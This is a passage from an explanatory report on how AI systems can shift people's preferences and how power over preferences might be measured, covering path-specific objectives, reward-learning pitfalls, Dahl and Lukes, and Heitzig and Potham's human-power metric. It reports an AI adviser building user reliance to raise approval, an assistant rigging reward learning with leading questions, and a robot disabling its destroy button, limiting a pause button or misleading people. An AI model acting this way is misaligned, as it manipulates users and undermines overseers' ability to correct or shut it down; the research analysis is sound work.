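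A large weight can also prevent a system from teaching. Suppose a student values an algebra lesson at −2 and would continue to without lessons, but would value it at 6 after a month of them. She always values a cartoon at 1. With a weight of 1, even after that month, a lesson scores 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 and a cartoon scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A system maximizing the penalized objective would therefore show her cartoons from the start.

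### Removing the incentive to control preferences

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the system's incentive to shift preferences, so that there is no shift to penalize. Their method applies to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Preferences qualify because it may be impossible, or unethical, to write down which ones a person should have. A share price can also qualify, since the law may forbid a trading system from deliberately moving it.

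The designer first splits the world into a delicate part Z and everything else, then picks a default action ā. A "path-specific objective" scores each possible action a by

U_{π, Z_ā, a}.

The objective is the total reward if the system takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards, with Z held at the values it would have had under the default action. Everything outside Z responds to the real action. Changing Z therefore gains the system no reward, which removes its instrumental control incentive over Z.

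Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent scores its plans as if the person stayed where they were, so pushing them gains nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. It doesn't deliberately exploit the person's position, but it doesn't try to keep them out of the river either.

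The designer still needs a baseline, and the paper offers three ways to estimate how Z would develop:

- simulate a trusted default policy
- use a rule for how Z tends to drift
- hold Z at its present value

If the default is Bob's natural course, showing him content scores −100 every evening, however much he would enjoy it once influenced. This method has no penalty weight to tune, and no penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh. But Carroll and colleagues list it as similar to natural-shifts reward, and it also pushes Derek into poetry. Holding Z at its present value is simpler, but the system then plans as though the person will not change any further.

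Farquhar and colleagues tested all three versions in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty by making good recommendations. To choose which recommenders population-based training would copy, they scored each one as if readers' interests had followed the baseline. Over 100 runs, each version slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

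These readers' preferences still drifted, however. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. The path-specific objective doesn't account for this drift because it ignores the system's real effect on Z. A company that used the objective without separately tracking preferences could remove the incentive to shift them and still miss years of drift.

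The method is also hard to apply outside a simulator. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects, because the designer has to know what would happen if an action changed the rest of the world while the person's preferences followed a different course. Nobody can run that experiment on a real person, so the designer has to rely on a model and its assumptions.

### Learning a goal that the system cannot influence

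A system that learns what someone wants while acting for them can influence both the person and the learning process. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) warn in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that such a system may manipulate the learning process in one direction, refuse to learn, or even choose actions that are worse under every reward function it considers possible.

"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" defines two desirable properties of a process that learns a reward function. The process is "unriggable" if the system can't steer it toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy. It is "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

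For example, a travel assistant assigns equal probability to Nina wanting a beach holiday and wanting a museum holiday. Booking the beach earns 10 if she wants the beach, booking museums earns 6 if she wants museums, and a wrong booking earns 0. The assistant can ask a neutral question, which people answer truthfully, or a leading one, which makes everyone who wants the beach and 80% of those who want museums answer "the beach".

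| How the assistant treats her answer | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer defines the goal | 8 | 9.6 |
| Her answer is evidence about what she already wanted | 8 | 5.6 |

If the answer defines the goal, the assistant does better by asking the leading question, because it produces the easier goal 90% of the time. If the answer is only evidence, "beach" raises the probability that she wanted the beach from 50% to just 56%. The assistant then does better by asking neutrally, because the leading question makes it book the wrong holiday more often.

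This works because Nina's wish was fixed before the question. If a month of beach photographs can change what she wants, the designer has to choose which wish the assistant should learn about. The assistant can't have influenced her wish from before the photographs, but using that wish ignores any later change in her tastes, even if she has since discovered a real love of the sea. Using her current wish would take that discovery into account, but the assistant helped to produce the wish. In Farquhar and colleagues' summary, Armstrong and colleagues propose a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the system had not acted, which again requires a no-system baseline.

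### Fixed limits on change

Enough reward can offset a penalty, but a fixed limit applies regardless of how much reward a system could earn by exceeding it. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being subject to several fixed limits. They report no experiments and don't specify the thresholds.

The coherence limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as a student's wish to watch videos and her goal of passing an exam. Let D_coh(t) measure how strongly the layers disagree at step t. The limit is

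Σ_t γ^t D_coh(t) ≤ ε_coh,

where γ can give later conflict less weight. Kanwal and Tran want short-term goals to change so that they support deeper commitments. The formula itself only counts disagreement, so a system could also satisfy it by persuading the student to stop caring about the exam. It could block useful therapy as well, because someone who starts to question a bad relationship may feel more conflict for months.

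The endorsement limit requires that the person, judging by their final preferences, would not be too dissatisfied with what happened. This should rule out turning Derek into a poet, since he ends up regretting it. Like Paul and Sunstein's test for nudges, it would allow Bob's conversion. Protecting Bob therefore depends on the other limits, including the rule that a system should not worsen factual errors.

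The influence limit compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The gap at step t is

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] ),

where d is a measure of distance between average preference states. Kanwal and Tran require the sum of these gaps to stay within a budget B, and each gap to stay below δ_max.

These formulas don't quite do what the accompanying text describes. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the whole gap built up by step t. A jump in one day and a slow drift over a year are equally acceptable if they end at the same distance. Limiting speed would require bounding how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of 1 that lasts 100 days uses up 100, while a shift of 10 that lasts five days uses up 50, so a small permanent gain from education can use more of the budget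 than a brief but drastic manipulation.

Comparing averages can miss some changes completely. If a feed is equally likely to push someone 10 points to the left or to the right, their expected position doesn't change and Δ(t) is zero. To detect this kind of change, the designer would have to average the distances between individual courses instead of taking the distance between the averages.

Even with better formulas, the outcome would depend on the choice of baseline in many cases. Suppose a therapy chatbot reduces a woman's dread of flying from 80 to 30 in two weeks, and δ_max is 20. Without any help, her dread would have stayed at 80, so the gap is 50 and the limit blocks the treatment. A human therapist might have reduced it to 70 in two weeks and to 30 in eight. Measured against the therapist, the gap at two weeks is 40, so the limit still blocks the treatment, but now because it worked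 too quickly. If the chatbot went at the therapist's pace, it would pass even if it reduced her dread by telling her that planes never crash, and only the separate limit on factual errors would block it.

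## Defining power over a person whose goals the system helps to produce

When a system shows natural Bob a conspiracy video on the first evening, it acts against his will. By the second evening he wants such videos, and the system gives him what he asks for. If power means getting one's way against someone's will, the system had power over Bob only on the first evening and lost it because it changed what he wants.

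*Studying power*, from Who Rules America?, quotes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as people's chance "to realize their own will" even when others resist. This definition works well when the other person's will is fixed, but badly when the powerful party can remove the wish to resist.

Mathematical definitions can fail in the same way. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) measures one person's power over another by a "menu", the set of outcomes the first can impose on the second, given everyone else's preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and Ben always gets whichever room he prefers. He prefers the large one, so Ana's menu for him has one item. She then praises the small room for a month, until he prefers it and moves in. Her menu for him still has one item, because his current preferences always decide the room. By this definition she never had any power over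 where he sleeps, although she caused him to move to the small room.

### What people would not otherwise do

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A police officer who makes drivers turn off a road they would have followed has power over them, but a bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right does not, since they already do so.

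Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities,

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability of the response if A acts and p₂ is its probability if A does not. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so M is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son swimming.

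Dahl had actions such as voting and reading in mind, but the formula also works if the response is a change in what someone wants. Showing Bob the content makes him a conspiracy theorist with probability 1, and doing nothing makes him one with probability 0, so M takes its maximum value of 1. This extension allows Bob's will to change, but it requires a baseline, which is difficult to choose.

The measure doesn't depend on what A intends, which makes it convenient to apply to AI systems. Dahl also distinguished the base of someone's power, the resources they could use, from the means by which they use those resources. The base has no effect until someone uses it. A video service's base might include its records of what people watch, and its means might be the order in which it lists videos.

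He doubted that all of this could be measured on one scale. He could get ten students to attend a Friday exam, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought it impossible to say which had more power without choosing arbitrarily how to compare them. The same problem arises in comparing a feed that slightly changes a million people's taste in music with a chatbot that completely changes one person's religion.

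### Wants shaped so that no conflict appears

Dahl and his colleagues also studied who won political disputes in New Haven, and concluded that different groups won on different issues. The political theorist Steven Lukes called this approach one-dimensional. He described it as a focus on decisions where there is "an observable conflict of (subjective) interests" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Lukes on power*, 2010). Critics before Lukes had added a second dimension, control of the agenda, which keeps some grievances from coming to a decision.

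Lukes added a third dimension, in which the powerful shape what people want, so that no conflict appears and no grievances need suppressing. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013) quotes his suggestion that giving people the desires one wants them to have is "the supreme exercise of power". Ana's month of praising the small room and Bob's second evening are both examples of this third dimension.

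Lukes defined the exercise of power as affecting someone contrary to their interests. Those interests can't simply be what the person currently wants, because power may have produced those wants, so he needs a standard of "real interests". *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) describes a common criticism that Lukes defines real interests by hypothetical desires, so an observer has to decide what the person would have wanted.

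In the DR-MDP, this is the problem of choosing a privileged θ*. The preferences a person would have kept without the system aren't always a safe choice. Natural Bob's may look safe for that reason, but tired Diana would also have kept hers, and many people would not call lying on the couch her real interest. Lukes's account explains why a person's contentment doesn't show whether they are under another's power, but it doesn't specify which reward function an engineer should use.

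Contentment is also hard to verify. The anthropologist James Scott argued from studies of slavery, serfdom and prison camps that people under domination often pretend to consent in public and express dissent elsewhere, so their wants may not have changed. Similarly, an employee who praises the company's AI assistant whenever her manager can read the chat may dislike it as much as ever.

Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences is another explanation of why people accept poor options. People adjust their desires to what they think is feasible, even when nobody persuades them to, like the fox who decides that grapes he can't reach must be sour. The tenant who stopped minding a temperature of 17 degrees may have adapted this way, and so may Omar, who came to like game shows after the recommender removed the documentaries.

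Others can cause such adaptation by controlling which options are feasible, as Omar's recommender did. A measure of power over preferences should therefore include any action that affects θ, whether it works through argument, repetition or a shortage of alternatives.

### Three measures of power over preferences

#### Steering capacity

Steering capacity is how far a system could determine a person's preferences if it used every action open to it. Its simplest form is the set of preference states the system can bring about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly treats one agent as having at least as much power as another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other can. Applied to θ, this definition leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, one system might be able to make people love football or cooking, and another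 opera or chess.

A single number can rank them all. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe a measure called "empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the state of its environment, or how much information the agent could transmit through what it does. Taking the AI system's actions as the input and the person's preferences as the output gives

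C = max I(a; θ′),

where I(a; θ′) is the number of bits that the person's next preference state θ′ reveals about the action a. The maximum is over how often the system takes each action.

If content always converts natural Bob and inaction always leaves him natural, C is 1 bit per step. If the content works nine times in ten, C is about 0.76 bits, and if it works one time in ten, about 0.05 bits. The set of reachable states is the same in all three cases, so we can't determine from the set alone how reliably the content converts him.

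Capacity measures how much control a system has over preferences, not how much it affects them. Suppose a service makes everyone more impatient, whatever it shows them. Its steering capacity over their patience is zero because its choice of action makes no difference, even though everyone would be more patient without it. This can't happen if the system has the option of doing nothing and that option has the same effect as having no system. Capacity is then zero only where Carroll and colleagues would call the person's reward function "uninfluenceable", meaning that every policy leaves preferences on their natural course.

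#### Exercised influence

Exercised influence is how far the system's actual policy π moves a person's preferences from the baseline:

D(π) = d( P(ξ^θ | π), P(ξ^θ | π_noop) ),

where ξ^θ is the sequence of preference states and d is a measure of distance between probability distributions. Carroll and colleagues ask only whether the two distributions differ, whereas D measures by how much. One choice for d is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. In a single step with two possible preference states, it equals the size of Dahl's M.

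*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses total variation to define the power of an AI adviser that can only send messages. The adviser's power is the largest change it could cause in what the person does and what happens to them, compared with having no adviser. This measures the power the adviser holds, whether or not it uses that power. Measuring instead the change that the adviser's actual policy causes in the person's preferences gives D.

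The largest possible deviation also differs from steering capacity. For example, one system might be able to leave Bob alone or make him a conspiracy theorist, while another can also make him a vegan or a monk. The largest deviation is 1 for both systems, which is the maximum total variation allows, but the first has a capacity of 1 bit and the second, with four possible results, has 2 bits. Neither measure reflects how much each change matters, so a system that can switch someone between preferring tea and preferring coffee also has a capacity of 1 bit.

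#### Gain or loss to a chosen self

The remaining measure is how much a policy helps or harms the person by the standards of one preference state:

G_θ(π) = EU_θ(π) − EU_θ(π_noop).

Carroll and colleagues' test of unambiguous desirability is based on this comparison. Oberman's index of disempowerment also measures loss by the person's initial utility, comparing what the person could originally have achieved alone with what they can expect after dealing with the adviser.

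| Measure | Published basis | Extension needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering capacity | Empowerment, and reachable preference states | Apply capacity to the system's actions and the person's preferences |
| Exercised influence | Carroll and colleagues' test for influence, and Oberman's largest deviation | Measure the size of the preference shift under the actual policy |
| Gain or loss to a self | Unambiguous desirability, and Oberman's loss by initial utility | Treat the result as a measure of power over what someone wants |

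The extensions are short, but other recent work doesn't already provide them. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* holds preferences fixed, and Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work. Heitzig and Potham allow people's goals to change, but their robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, because they measure the person's own power to reach many possible goals. Kanwal and Tran let a system change preferences, but they use their influence limit to restrict the system's behaviour, not to define power.

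### Bob's three evenings

The following calculations for Bob are this report's own, using Carroll and colleagues' values. Bob starts in the natural state, and the system can set his next preference state at will on each of three evenings. It can therefore produce eight sequences of later preferences, which amounts to 3 bits, or one per evening. This count includes his preferences after the third evening. Without them, it would be 2 bits.

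| Policy | Steering capacity | Distance from baseline (total variation) | Average number of changed states | Natural Bob's gain | Influenced Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show content on one evening | 3 bits | 1 | 1 | −110 | 200 |
| Toss a coin each evening | 3 bits | 0.875 | 1.5 | −165 | 300 |
| Show content every evening | 3 bits | 1 | 3 | −330 | 600 |

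Capacity is 3 bits in every row because it depends on what the system could do, and it is the same whichever Bob is judging. But the two Bobs disagree about whether constant influence is better than inaction. Natural Bob scores constant influence at −300 and inaction at 30, a loss of 330. Influenced Bob scores them at 300 and −300, a gain of 600.

Adding −330 and 600 would again assume a common scale for the two Bobs. They disagree whatever scale each one uses, because rescaling can't turn a loss into a gain.

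Total variation over the whole sequence is a poor measure of how much the system changed Bob. It reaches its maximum after a single evening of content, because one certain departure from the baseline is enough to distinguish the two policies. It is lower when the system tosses a coin every evening to decide whether to show the content than when it shows the content once, because the coin tosses might never result in any content. Counting the preference states that differ from the baseline gives a more sensible ranking.

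A stranger defect is that the gains and losses leave out the change in Bob himself. Natural Bob's reward function scores only what the system shows him, so his loss of 330 comes entirely from having to watch the videos, not from becoming a conspiracy theorist. He would lose the same 330 if he watched all three evenings and remained unconvinced.

A designer can fix this by also scoring the change in preferences, or by modeling what Bob does with his new beliefs. If Bob stops speaking to his sister, for example, natural Bob can score that too.

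### Four tests

A good measure should give sensible results in cases more familiar than Bob's. The pupil in the first row below has the same values as the earlier algebra student (a lesson is worth −2 at first and 6 after a month, and a cartoon is always worth 1). Without the teacher, she would watch 20 cartoons instead of having 20 lessons. The advertisement makes one viewer in a hundred want a new phone. Rosa asks a coaching app to help her enjoy running, and it succeeds.

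| Case | Steering capacity | Exercised influence | Initial self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher interests a pupil in algebra | 1 bit | 1 | −60 | 100 |
| An advertiser sells phones (per viewer) | 0.005 bits | 0.01 | Loses | Gains |
| A system could convert Bob but never does | 1 bit per evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An app makes Rosa enjoy running | 1 bit | 1 | Gains, if her wish to change counts | Gains |

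The teacher's results look like those of the system that converts Bob, since the initial self loses, the later self gains, and the teacher completely controls the outcome. Most people would still rather send a child to the teacher. The measures correctly show that teachers have a great deal of power, but they give no grounds for objecting to how this one used it.

The advertiser has very little power over any one viewer. But if ten million people see the advertisement, 100,000 of them will want a phone they didn't want before. Dahl's warning applies here, since there is no obvious rule for converting a small effect on many people into a large effect on a few. And if people only learn from the advertisement that the phone has a better camera, it may have changed their beliefs rather than their preferences.

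The idle system shows why power held and power used need separate measures. Its exercised influence over Bob is zero, yet a company that owns a system able to change what Bob wants still seems to have power over him, even if it doesn't use the system. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom supports this view, because it treats being subject to someone else's arbitrary will as a loss of freedom even if that person never acts on it. Oberman cites Pettit for this reason when measuring what people can secure regardless of what an adviser tells them.

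Power can also have effects without anyone using it. Lukes pointed out that people may censor themselves because they anticipate how the powerful will react. A user who knows that one search about dieting could fill her feed with diet videos may avoid the topic, even though the recommender has shown her none.

The meaning of "could" also matters. A trained recommender that never shows conspiracy content can't convert Bob as it stands, but the company that owns it could retrain it next week, so the power belongs mainly to the company. Heitzig and Potham's model represents restraint by including, at each point, only the actions that the robot has not already committed itself to avoiding. On the same principle, a commitment that the company can't reverse would lower its steering capacity over Bob, but a line in a privacy policy that it can edit next week would not.

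Rosa's case involves as much capacity for influence, and as much exercised influence, as the teacher's, but Rosa asked for the change. The model can count her request in her favour only if her initial self scores both each run and the change in her preferences.

Her request to enjoy running also did not include becoming dependent on the app's praise. Since she agreed only to let the app change her taste for running, a designer could calculate its steering capacity over that taste separately from its steering capacity over everything else she wants. Kanwal and Tran's endorsement limit suggests also checking at the end whether, looking back, she would prefer a readily available alternative, such as the same training with fewer notifications. Her approval is weaker evidence if the app's own messages gave her the idea of asking to enjoy running.

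### When using power creates more of it

Steering capacity need not stay constant. Oberman models a person who follows an AI adviser's messages a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can make the person more reliant:

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. For example, a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first may stop checking after a year, and may no longer be able to find the way alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places, but the assistant has much more control over the route.

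The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance but lowers approval by 0.1 points. More reliant users approve more of whatever they get, so building reliance raises approval in later rounds. In Oberman's worked example, η is 0.01, reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. The best policy never builds reliance if the relationship starts afresh after 15 rounds, but it does if the relationship lasts 16.

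With no limit on the relationship's length, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser should build reliance for 64 rounds and then stop, by which point the person follows its messages about 47% of the time. A company that measured the adviser's power only at launch would find almost none. Oberman shows that checking individual messages doesn't help either, because by definition no message can shift behaviour by more than the current ε. A rule setting that limit therefore allows every message while ε keeps rising.

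The model is deliberately simple. People either follow the advice or ignore it, and never use it to work out a better plan of their own. Their goals also stay fixed. In the worked example, the person values a hard task at 1 and an easy one at 0, and the adviser always recommends the easy one. At 47% reliance, the person loses 0.47 points per round.

Suppose, going beyond Oberman's model, that the adviser also changed the person's goals, so that the person came to value the easy task at 1 and the hard one at 0. They would then lose nothing by their new goals but the full point per round by their old ones, because they would choose the easy task even when they ignored the adviser. An index that always used current goals would therefore fall to zero just as the adviser's influence became complete. Using initial goals avoids this, but it also records a loss when someone has good reasons for changing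 their mind.

### Power and wrongful influence

None of these measures shows whether influence is wrong. Definitions of manipulation usually add a condition about how the influence works, whom it serves or what someone intended.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make judgements, often covertly. Persuasion, by contrast, can give people reasons to evaluate consciously. The teacher can persuade by explaining why algebra is interesting and letting the pupil disagree. A feed that makes people anxious because anxious people keep scrolling would be manipulating them. Bob's model can't show whether the content persuades or manipulates him, because it specifies that the content converts him but not how.

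*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a work on robots that adapt to their users, defines a manipulative robot partly as one that steers people toward its own or its designer's objectives rather than the user's "reflective interests". One of its examples is a rehabilitation robot that avoids difficult but necessary exercises because patients are happier and use it more when the exercises are comfortable. Such a robot might not change the patients' preferences at all, since they already preferred comfort, so its exercised influence over θ could be zero even though it harmed them.

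This definition is plausible when applied to the robot, but it brings back Lukes's difficulty, because somebody has to decide what a person's reflective interests are. That seems fairly easy when a patient comes in to regain the use of a leg, and much harder when someone opens a video app with no particular aim.

A test based on intention is harder to apply to AI. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that in most current cases, a person uses a generative system to produce manipulative content, so one can ask what that person intended. Future systems may work out what persuades each individual and write the messages without human direction. A definition based on the operator's intentions could then miss influence that a victim would find just as objectionable. Asking human reviewers to label manipulative replies during training would help only if they can recognize manipulation,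 and they are least likely to recognize it when it is covert.

Intention may be more useful for assigning blame. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, distinguishes people who knowingly dominate others from those who do so without realizing it, and treats the difference as a moral one. The amount of influence can be the same in both cases. A company might build a feed that unintentionally shifts people's politics, but once its own experiments show the shift, it can no longer claim to be unaware of it.

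## Measuring the person's own power without fixing their goals

A designer can also measure how much the person, rather than the system, could still achieve across many possible goals. This measure doesn't depend on what the person wants now, so a system that protected the person's ability to achieve those goals seemingly wouldn't have to choose between natural Bob and influenced Bob.

### Empowerment in bits

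Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment is a channel capacity that can measure a person's own control as well as a system's steering capacity over θ. For the person, the channel's input is their actions and its output is the later state of the world. If nothing depends on chance, a person's empowerment over a fixed number of steps equals log₂ of the number of different states they can bring about.

Suppose Priya is in a room laid out as a three-by-three grid of tiles. At each step she can stay where she is or move one tile north, south, east or west. If she tries to move into an obstacle, she stays in place.

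| Priya's position | Tiles she can reach in one step | Empowerment | Tiles she can reach in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Centre, with a robot parked on the tile to the north | 4 | 2 bits | 8 | 3 bits |

Extra actions don't increase an agent's empowerment if they only duplicate the effects of other actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and one leads to another. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose each state half the time. Choosing uniformly among the 100 actions would convey only 0.08 bits, so the definition uses the way of choosing that conveys the most information. The definition in *Empowerment* (2013) includes only effects that the agent can later perceive, so a switch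 for a lamp in a sealed room would not increase empowerment.

Empowerment counts the states a person can reach, whether or not anyone would want them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and a robot chooses between two ways of setting up her surroundings. The first gives her a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but she can't attain any goal. The second lets her attain whichever goal she has, with certainty, but allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximizes empowerment chooses the first.

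### Counting the goals a person can attain

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure that counts attainable goals instead, called ICCEA ("informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous") power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from explicit axioms. Both versions build the score in the same order.

Both versions start with a list of possible goals. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which Priya is in the kitchen, and she attains it by reaching one of them. The 2025 version requires every possible course of events to fulfil at least one goal, and the 2026 version requires every state to belong to at least one.

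The robot then predicts how the person would act when pursuing each goal. The 2025 model assumes that people act from habit some of the time and otherwise choose by a logit rule, so they usually pick good actions but make mistakes. It also assumes that they have fixed expectations about how other people will behave, which reflect social norms, and that they expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. This pessimism gives the robot a reason to make promises, because people can plan better once it has ruled out bad actions. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that real people are this pessimistic. The 2026 version can use any model of how people would pursue each goal, and includes a similar one as an example.

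The next step is the person's chance of success. In the 2026 version, the capability C(s, g) is 1 if the current state s already fulfils goal g. Otherwise it is

C(s, g) = γ_h E[ C(s′, g) ],

where s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount slightly below 1. If events end without fulfilling g, C is 0. The result is the probability of attaining the goal, with later success counting for less. It depends on the robot's own policy as well as on what people do.

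A person's power combines these capabilities across all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ.

Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ has to be above 1, and both papers favour 2, which gives more weight to reliable outcomes. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which gives a 50% chance at each of four goals, is worth log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

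For a group, the 2026 version uses

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

where h runs over the people. Those with the least power have the most effect on the total. If ξ is 1, taking away someone's last bit lowers the score by more than any gain could raise it for another person who already has a bit.

The long-term score is then

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[ ( Σ_{u≥t} γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−η P(s_u)) )^ρ ],

where γ_r discounts the future, η penalizes periods of low power and ρ penalizes uncertainty. The 2025 version takes a simpler discounted sum, also weighted against periods of low power. In both versions, the robot favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest, as some protection against errors in the metric.

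### What a robot would do with the score

The 2026 paper proves that seven axioms determine the formula for individual power, apart from the unit and the value of ζ. For example, relabeling the goals must not change a person's power, unattainable goals must add nothing to it, and a person's powers in two unrelated situations must add up. The axioms leave more choices open elsewhere, so Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest permitted form for C and, for time and uncertainty, the forms that discourage inequality and risk.

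Because the score allows for human error, a robot that maximizes it won't offer people as many options as possible. If each option fulfils a different goal, the score is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. Going from six options to 20 would raise the person's empowerment from 2.6 bits to 4.3 but lower their power from 1.09 bits to 0.65, because they would pick the wrong option more often.

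The robot also asks for confirmation before acting, though how many times depends on small details of the formula. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99, the robot asks twice under the 2025 formula and once under the 2026 formula. The 2026 formula also discounts the time that the successful round takes.

Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless it predicts that people will press it too often. In one numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and the robot keeps the pause button working only if the chance of a press at each step is below about one in eleven.

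The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other. In one of the 2025 examples, two people can each cooperate or defect. If their beliefs are correct, one cooperates and attains her goal a third of the time, while the other defects and always attains his. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate and each succeeds three-quarters of the time. The robot prefers the second case, so it has a reason to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable, and suggest that designers who want to prevent it add a penalty for false expectations.

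Their one learning experiment used a small gridworld in which a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach. This is good evidence that the score can produce helpful behaviour in a simple case. It provides little evidence about preference change, because the robot could not affect what the person wanted. The 2026 paper adds proofs and numerical examples but leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

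Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with the newer measure of individual power in 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.58, where 1 would mean they ranked the states in the same order. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so useless switches could not have caused the disagreement. A robot choosing the best state by one measure would often choose a different state by the other.

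### Why leave out the person's current goals?

Heitzig and Potham avoid estimating a person's current goals because preferences change, behaviour doesn't fully reveal them, and predictions of them are uncertain. Since the system doesn't try to satisfy an estimate of what someone wants, it can't lock them into an outdated preference. It still needs to know how reliably Maya would act on a preference for football or for cooking, though not which she prefers, so half of the problem with her click record remains.

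The approach also removes a reward for steering people toward easy goals. Nina's travel assistant could earn more reward by asking a leading question, because it made her more likely to ask for a beach holiday, which was easier to provide. Suppose the assistant instead maximizes her power, books whatever she asks for, and treats beach and museum holidays as her two possible goals. With a neutral question, she can get either one, so her power is 1 bit. With the leading question, she would always get a beach holiday if she wanted one, but would get a museum holiday only 20% of the time if she wanted that. Her power would fall to log₂(1 + 0.04), or about 0.06 bits, so the assistant would ask the neutral question.

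### Options that stay open while wants change

Now suppose that the assistant shows Nina beach photographs for a month, until she no longer wants to visit museums, and then asks neutrally. Her score stays at 1 bit because the assistant would still book a museum holiday if she asked for one, even though she never does.

| What the assistant does | Chance of getting the beach if she wants it | Chance of getting museums if she wants them | Nina's power |
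|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a neutral question | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Stops offering museum holidays | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Asks a leading question | 100% | 20% | 0.06 bits |
| Gives her a habit of tapping "beach" that overrides her wishes half the time | 100% | 50% | 0.32 bits |
| Changes what she wants, then asks neutrally | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

The metric detects missing options, misleading questions and habits that work against a person's aims. It would also flag the recommender that removed Omar's documentaries. But it can't detect the change that matters most in Bob's case, because it measures what people could get if they wanted it, not whether they still want it.

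Nina can still visit any museum she likes, so a defender can correctly reply that she has lost no power in the ordinary sense of having options. But the 2026 paper cites Lukes to support treating the ability to attain goals as a key part of power, and his third dimension of power concerns the shaping of what people want. By his account, someone could have power over Nina while all her options stayed open.

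The assistant gains nothing by changing Nina's wants, which is an advantage over a system that scores higher when she wants the beach. But it also loses nothing by changing them, so the score doesn't protect against side effects. If beach photographs were the easiest way to fill the screen, the score would give the assistant no reason to stop showing them, even if they changed what she wants.

In practice, the habit in the table may be hard to tell apart from the changed want, because Nina keeps tapping "beach" in both cases. Her score falls by about two-thirds if the designer puts the tapping down to habit, but stays the same if the designer puts it down to a new preference. To tell which it is, the designer has to ask Nina or run an experiment, such as moving the button and seeing whether she looks for it.

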